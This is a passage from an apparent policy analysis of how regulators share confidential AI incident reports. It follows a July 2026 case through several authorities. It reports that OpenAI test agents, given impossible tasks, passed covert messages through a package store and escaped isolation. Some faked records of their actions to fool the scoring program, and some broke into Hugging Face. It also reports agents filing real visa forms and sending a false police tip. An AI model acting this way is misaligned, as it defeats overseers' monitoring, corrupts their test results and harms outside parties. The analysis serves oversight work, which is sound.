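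A ban on using a report as evidence only partly solves the problem, because an investigator who has read that a model switched off its monitoring knows what to ask the developer for. The receiving agency can reduce this risk by keeping staff who read shared reports off enforcement cases, but a small office may have only one or two people who understand the subject. In Illinois, the Attorney General will receive incident reports directly, so one office will have both the reports and the power to sue.

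Enforcers can also get information without a shared report. The California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in November. The office's public *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

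Nothing in the complaint suggests that this number came from a report to Cal OES. According to Mission Local, a Cal OES official had told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The lawsuit therefore does not show that a confidential filing was misused, but it does give company lawyers a reason to be careful about what they tell any state office, whatever confidentiality terms apply.

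### Breaches at regulators

Regulators have also lost control of confidential files to hackers.

On 9 December 2020 the European Medicines Agency announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. The attackers had accessed documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their COVID-19 vaccine, and Moderna later reported that the attackers had accessed some of its documents too. Some of the stolen material appeared online in January 2021. The agency found that the attackers had altered some of the correspondence before releasing it, in a way that could damage trust in vaccines. The agency's work on the vaccines continued on schedule.

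From 23 to 26 January 2024 an intruder had access to the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system run by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Chemical plants had used it to submit their security plans and descriptions of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder could not reach the keys. CISA took the system offline, notified the companies and told users to change any reused passwords. The chemical security law that let CISA collect these files had expired in July 2023, but the tool still held them six months later.

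The third breach was at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks. In February 2025 it discovered that attackers had been reading staff emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that the attackers had accessed more than 150,000 messages, and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY afterwards sent the regulator less information electronically.

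These cases show why authorities should keep AI reports out of ordinary email, encrypt them with keys stored elsewhere, and delete them once they are no longer needed. The altered vaccine documents also show why an authority should record a cryptographic hash of each report when it arrives. If a doctored version appears online, the authority can prove that it differs from the original without publishing the original.

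The cases provide less evidence about the danger of sharing between authorities. In each one, the attackers broke into a body that collected information directly from companies, so the breach could have happened even if that body had never shared a file. Each extra copy gives attackers another place to look, but the added risk depends on the recipient. Sending one summary to a well-protected institute may add less risk than leaving it in a neglected mailbox at the first office.

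A leak could also do more lasting harm in AI than in some other fields. A company can change a leaked password in minutes, but it would need much longer to redesign the monitoring of its internal models, and a competitor that had learned its research plans would still know them.

### Safeguards and what they cost

An authority can reduce these risks with a few fairly simple controls, but most of them make the report less useful to the people who need it.

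| Safeguard | What it does | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Named readers | Keeps the report from staff who do not need it | A reader cannot consult a colleague who might recognise the problem |
| Viewing without copying | Leaves no file at the recipient's office to steal or request | Readers cannot easily check calculations or compare reports, and may have to travel |
| Access logs | Show who opened the report and when | Someone must review the logs, or they only help after a leak |
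| Marked copies | Help to trace a leaked copy to one reader | The sender must prepare each copy, and the files no longer match |
| Limits on onward sharing | Stop the report reaching bodies the sender has not assessed | The recipient may have to wait for permission while a danger continues |

Besides improving security, viewing without copying can limit disclosure under public records laws, which generally apply to documents that an authority holds. If a CAISI scientist reads a summary on a screen in Albany and takes no copy, CAISI may have nothing to release. The scientist's notes would still be federal records, so they should contain conclusions rather than long extracts.

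This method suits a short passage about a developer's security, but it is a poor way to study hundreds of test results because the scientist cannot run new calculations on them.

Marked copies usually contain a visible name or small hidden differences. Marking discourages leaks, but two marked copies of the same developer text will have different hashes. The sender should compute the hash from the developer's original and send that hash with the marked copy. Marks also do not stop someone from retyping or summarising the report.

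A ban on onward sharing needs an exception for emergencies. The sender could agree in advance that the recipient may warn others about an imminent danger without asking first, provided the warning leaves out the developer's name and technical details. The recipient would tell the sender about the warning within a day.

Few reports need every control. For a routine incident report, limiting access to named readers and keeping a log should be enough. An authority could then prevent copying only of the pages that describe a developer's monitoring or security, and let staff work normally with the rest.

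### Does wider sharing make developers less candid?

Companies and regulators often argue that people will write less in a report if more officials can read it. The European Commission made a version of this argument in the X case, claiming that disclosure would undermine the purpose of risk reporting and the Commission's dialogue with the platform. The European Ombudsman thought this unlikely, because platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and the Commission can fine them.

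That answer works less well for internal-use summaries, whose contents the state laws leave open, and not at all for voluntary testing.

The best-known evidence from another field comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential system in 1975 for pilots and others to report safety problems. The FAA handed the system to NASA the following year because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and the FAA may not use them for enforcement except when they involve accidents or crimes. The system has since received more than two million reports.

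NASA publishes many of these reports with identifying details removed, so pilots evidently accept a very wide readership. They seem to care more about who can identify and punish them. The comparison with AI is imperfect because there are many thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and pilots have few trade secrets to lose.

The banks' reaction to the 2025 breach suggests that poor security can also reduce reporting, although the banks changed how they sent information and may not have changed what they were willing to say. Officials can become less open too. According to a report cited by the House Judiciary Committee, a senior Commission official told other regulators that colleagues had moved from email to an encrypted app and that many had set their messages to delete automatically. If this is accurate, the Commission is losing records because its officials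 fear exposure.

On this evidence, developers probably care less about how many authorities read a report than about what those authorities can do with it and how well they protect it. A firm limit on using reports for enforcement should therefore keep developers more candid than a short list of recipients would. However, unless the limit leaves enforcers free to gather the same facts elsewhere, a developer could report serious misconduct and then argue that nobody may act on it.

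From January 2027, New York will be able to test the claim directly. Its summaries can be shared more widely than California's, so the DFS office could ask developers for their California versions and check whether these contain details missing from its own. Matching summaries would be less conclusive, because a developer might have made both vague.

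## One incident followed through several authorities

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case for examining whether confidentiality rules leave each authority with only some of the information. It happened during an internal test and mainly involved an unreleased model. Authorities in California, Washington, Brussels and London all had reason to want the facts.

They lacked those facts in July mainly because most had no clear right to a report, not because of confidentiality. California officials concluded that their law did not require a report for this incident. Confidentiality has mattered more since then, because the AI Office has been collecting evidence that nobody outside the EU is known to have seen.

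### What happened, and when OpenAI knew

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which AI agents must exploit flaws in practice software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages in a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

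Narayan notes that most of the agents were instances of an unreleased research model. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it never intended to release this model and that only a few employees used it. The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers, but OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test.

The dates matter for judging who could have told whom:

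- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack, but did not know whose agents were responsible.
- **19 July:** A monitoring alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, compared evidence with Hugging Face and concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.
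- **21 July:** OpenAI made this public.
- **28 July:** OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also compromised accounts on other services.

OpenAI did not know about its role before 20 July, so it could not have told any authority. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but no government had information about OpenAI's role to compare with that report.

### What each authority learned

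| | OpenAI's duty to report | What the authority heard, when and from whom | Could it pass this on? | Is it known to have done so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | None, according to state officials | No report to Cal OES is known; the Attorney General later got information from OpenAI | Cal OES could have sent an incident report to Washington, but not clearly to other states or abroad | No transfer known; the Attorney General published some facts in a lawsuit |
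| EU AI Office | Disputed | OpenAI told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, before its announcement; the contents are not public | Yes, to national authorities that need it; outside the EU, only to regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | Not public |
| US federal bodies | No clear duty | The President's science adviser had received a briefing by 23 July; its source is not public | Usually to other federal agencies; to states and foreign authorities only with legal authority or a waiver | Not public |
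| AISI | None | Whether OpenAI told AISI before 21 July is not public | Usually, unless a contract forbids it | Not public |

California's position is defensible. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the incident did not meet the threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already argued in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the state laws might not cover it. The attack did not cause the harm that most of the reporting categories require. The remaining category covers deceptive models, and Arnold and Llerena thought its condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. They also could not tell from public evidence whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

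METR's August findings strengthen the case that the incident involved deception. The agents had researched how to fake or delete records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale fakes. The fakes were mainly aimed at the program that scored the test, but they could also mislead OpenAI's staff. It is still a matter of judgement whether an attack that did limited damage shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first, when it decides whether to file a report.

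Cal OES may also have learned about the research model from the internal-use summaries that OpenAI, as a large developer, must send it. These summaries are exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them mentioned the model.

The AI Office received the earliest publicly known notice. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of incidents before announcing those incidents publicly (Foo, 2026). OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack only a day before its announcement, so the Commission probably learned of it only hours before the public did.

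It is unclear whether that notice was a formal incident report, partly because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required one. The Commission has also said little about OpenAI's report on the German wiki that the company's agents took over. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. The wiki incident happened in the spring, and the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

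In Washington, the science adviser Michael Kratsios had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. Hugging Face did not name the law enforcement agencies it had contacted. CAISI or the NSA may have had a full account in July without any public sign of it.

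Members of Congress apparently had no confidential report on the incident. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), relied on OpenAI's announcements and press reports.

UK AISI commented on the attack within days, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* It soon had to explain an incident of its own, in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during its August tests. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that these actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Before publishing its findings, AISI notified GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and contacted others affected. Officials in Sacramento and Brussels also learned about GPT-5.6 Sol's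 behaviour from the published findings.

### Why the authorities did not know more

The gaps have several causes, and some have more than one.

| Gap | Main cause | Would free sharing have closed it? |
|---|---|---|
| No authority is known to have heard about the warning signs before the attack | Missing mandate to report near misses; OpenAI also misjudged the signs | No |
| Cal OES received no known incident report | Reporting threshold | Partly, if the AI Office had forwarded what it knew |
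| Federal agencies and AISI had no clear right to a report | Missing mandate | Partly, in the same way |
| The US government no longer requires developers to share safety test results | Political decision | No |
| The AI Office's information is not known to have reached authorities outside the EU | Confidentiality limit | Yes |
| Cal OES has no clear power to send CAISI OpenAI's internal-use summaries | Confidentiality limit | Yes, though the summaries may contain nothing relevant |
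| No independent investigator is known to have examined the whole incident | Missing mandate | No |
| The AI Office was still assessing OpenAI's replies in December | Possibly lack of staff | Partly, if other institutes had helped with the analysis |

The gap before the attack may be the most serious, because an earlier response might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the software store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and some unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline and told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the vulnerability the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July,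 and agents were inside Hugging Face's systems four days later.

A duty to report near misses might have alerted an authority before the attack, but only with a short deadline. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the discovery on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July. The agency receiving the report would still have needed someone who could recognise the danger, and Cal OES has no express power under SB 53 to stop a test.

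In August, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Monitoring would help OpenAI's staff notice an incident, but Cal OES could not count on hearing about one unless the reporting threshold also changed.

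The political decision in the table is the Trump administration's withdrawal of a 2023 executive order that, according to Fortune (2026), required frontier developers to share safety test information with the federal government. The order covered tests rather than incidents, so it might not have produced a report on the break-in, but it could have given federal officials some earlier knowledge of what OpenAI's models could do.

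Lack of staff is harder to prove. The AI Office unit with the new enforcement powers had 36 people in late July, according to The Next Web. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in August. That is roughly one person per company, before counting any other work. But the unsettled law on unreleased models could equally explain a slow assessment.

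### What free sharing would have changed

Even if every authority could have sent its documents to every other authority from the start, it would have made little difference in July. The AI Office could have forwarded OpenAI's notice to Cal OES, CAISI and AISI, but they would have received it at most a day before the public announcement. The notice would also have been incomplete, since OpenAI was still disclosing other compromised accounts a week later.

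Free sharing would have helped more from August onwards. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. If the companies answered fully, the AI Office now has evidence that would be useful to every authority in the table.

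This evidence bears on both sides of the argument about how much confidentiality matters.

### The case that confidentiality splits oversight

The AI Office has collected evidence that CAISI and AISI do not have. They lack it because Article 78(5) restricts what the Office may send abroad, and neither institute clearly counts as a regulatory authority. If the Office could share its reports with them, the missing reporting duties in Washington and London would matter less, because only one authority would need a right to each report.

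Published accounts are not a full substitute. OpenAI gave METR considerable access, including more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, but it chose the dates METR could investigate, which excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but a regulator with the power to demand documents would not need a company's invitation.

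Arnold and Llerena add that reports on internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing these reports, since the federal government will often be the main body able to act on them. For example, an official who wanted to know about the research model before the attack had few places to look other than OpenAI's internal-use summaries.

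### The case that confidentiality is a minor cause

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, places the main problem earlier in the process. It notes that the public learned about the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government testers. Existing reporting rules did not reliably ensure that anyone reported or independently investigated the incidents, or that other developers learned from them.

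GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons across the industry.

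None of the seven is about transfers between authorities. The one on lessons for the industry comes closest, but there GovAI wants other developers to learn from a failure. This omission is only moderate evidence that confidentiality is unimportant, because a brief about incident reporting would naturally focus on getting the reports in the first place.

The Hugging Face case supports GovAI's priorities for July. Reports of near misses could have reached an authority before the attack. Free sharing between authorities would have circulated only one short notice, about a day before the news was public, and most of the gaps in the table would have remained at least partly open.

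If legislators followed GovAI's advice, Cal OES would receive reports on incidents like this one, and independent investigators would produce much fuller accounts than a state form provides. California could send the incident reports to Washington, but it is unclear whether it could send them to New York or Brussels. Better reporting would therefore make the limits on sharing more harmful, so legislators should widen the sharing clauses when they widen the reporting duties.

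### The visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed a less harmful incident in which a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The model used the real State Department form after the practice copy failed to load. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

Anthropic itself reported the applications to the federal government. It is not known whether it also told Cal OES, the AI Office or AISI before its public disclosure.

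The incident probably fell below California's threshold, because it injured nobody and is hard to connect to a catastrophe, but it resembles a control incident under the voluntary federal practices.

Confidentiality had even less to do with this delay. A federal department had received the first applications in May, but an incomplete form doesn't necessarily show that an AI agent sent it, and the department had no such finding to share. GovAI's recommendation about tracing agents' actions would be more useful here than a new legal gateway.

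Another Anthropic incident involved a similar delay. In July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

But the visa applications also show what an authority can miss if it sees only one report. The agents in the OpenAI test had impossible tasks, and Anthropic's model had a form that would not load. In both cases, agents that could not finish their work in the test environment went outside it. An official with both reports could warn developers to check for broken tasks before a test. Both companies published enough for anyone to make this comparison, but companies will not always do so.

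### Later routes to the facts

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did not need a report under SB 53 to investigate. His office started looking into OpenAI after the attack, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it had shared information with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

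The lawsuit has already made new information available to other authorities. As soon as the complaint was public, CAISI, AISI and the AI Office could read its figure of more than 80 losses of control, even if no agreement allowed Bonta's office to send them its files.

More evidence may follow, because each side in a US lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other. These could include internal messages that no incident report would contain. But the process may take years, and a judge can keep trade secrets out of the public court file. The case could also settle before much of the evidence comes out. A lawsuit is therefore a poor way to warn another government about a current danger, though it may eventually give a fuller account than OpenAI chose to publish.

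The Commission could open its own formal investigations in December, and the companies could face fines of up to 3% of annual sales. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, so OpenAI might challenge the Commission's powers before the Commission reaches any findings.

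A formal investigation would give the AI Office a larger file, but Article 78 would still keep that file confidential. CAISI and AISI should therefore ask OpenAI for copies of its replies to the AI Office, since the company can usually share its own documents. Bonta's lawyers could demand the same replies in the California case. OpenAI would probably object. Even if the judge ordered it to hand them over, a protective order might stop California from sharing them.
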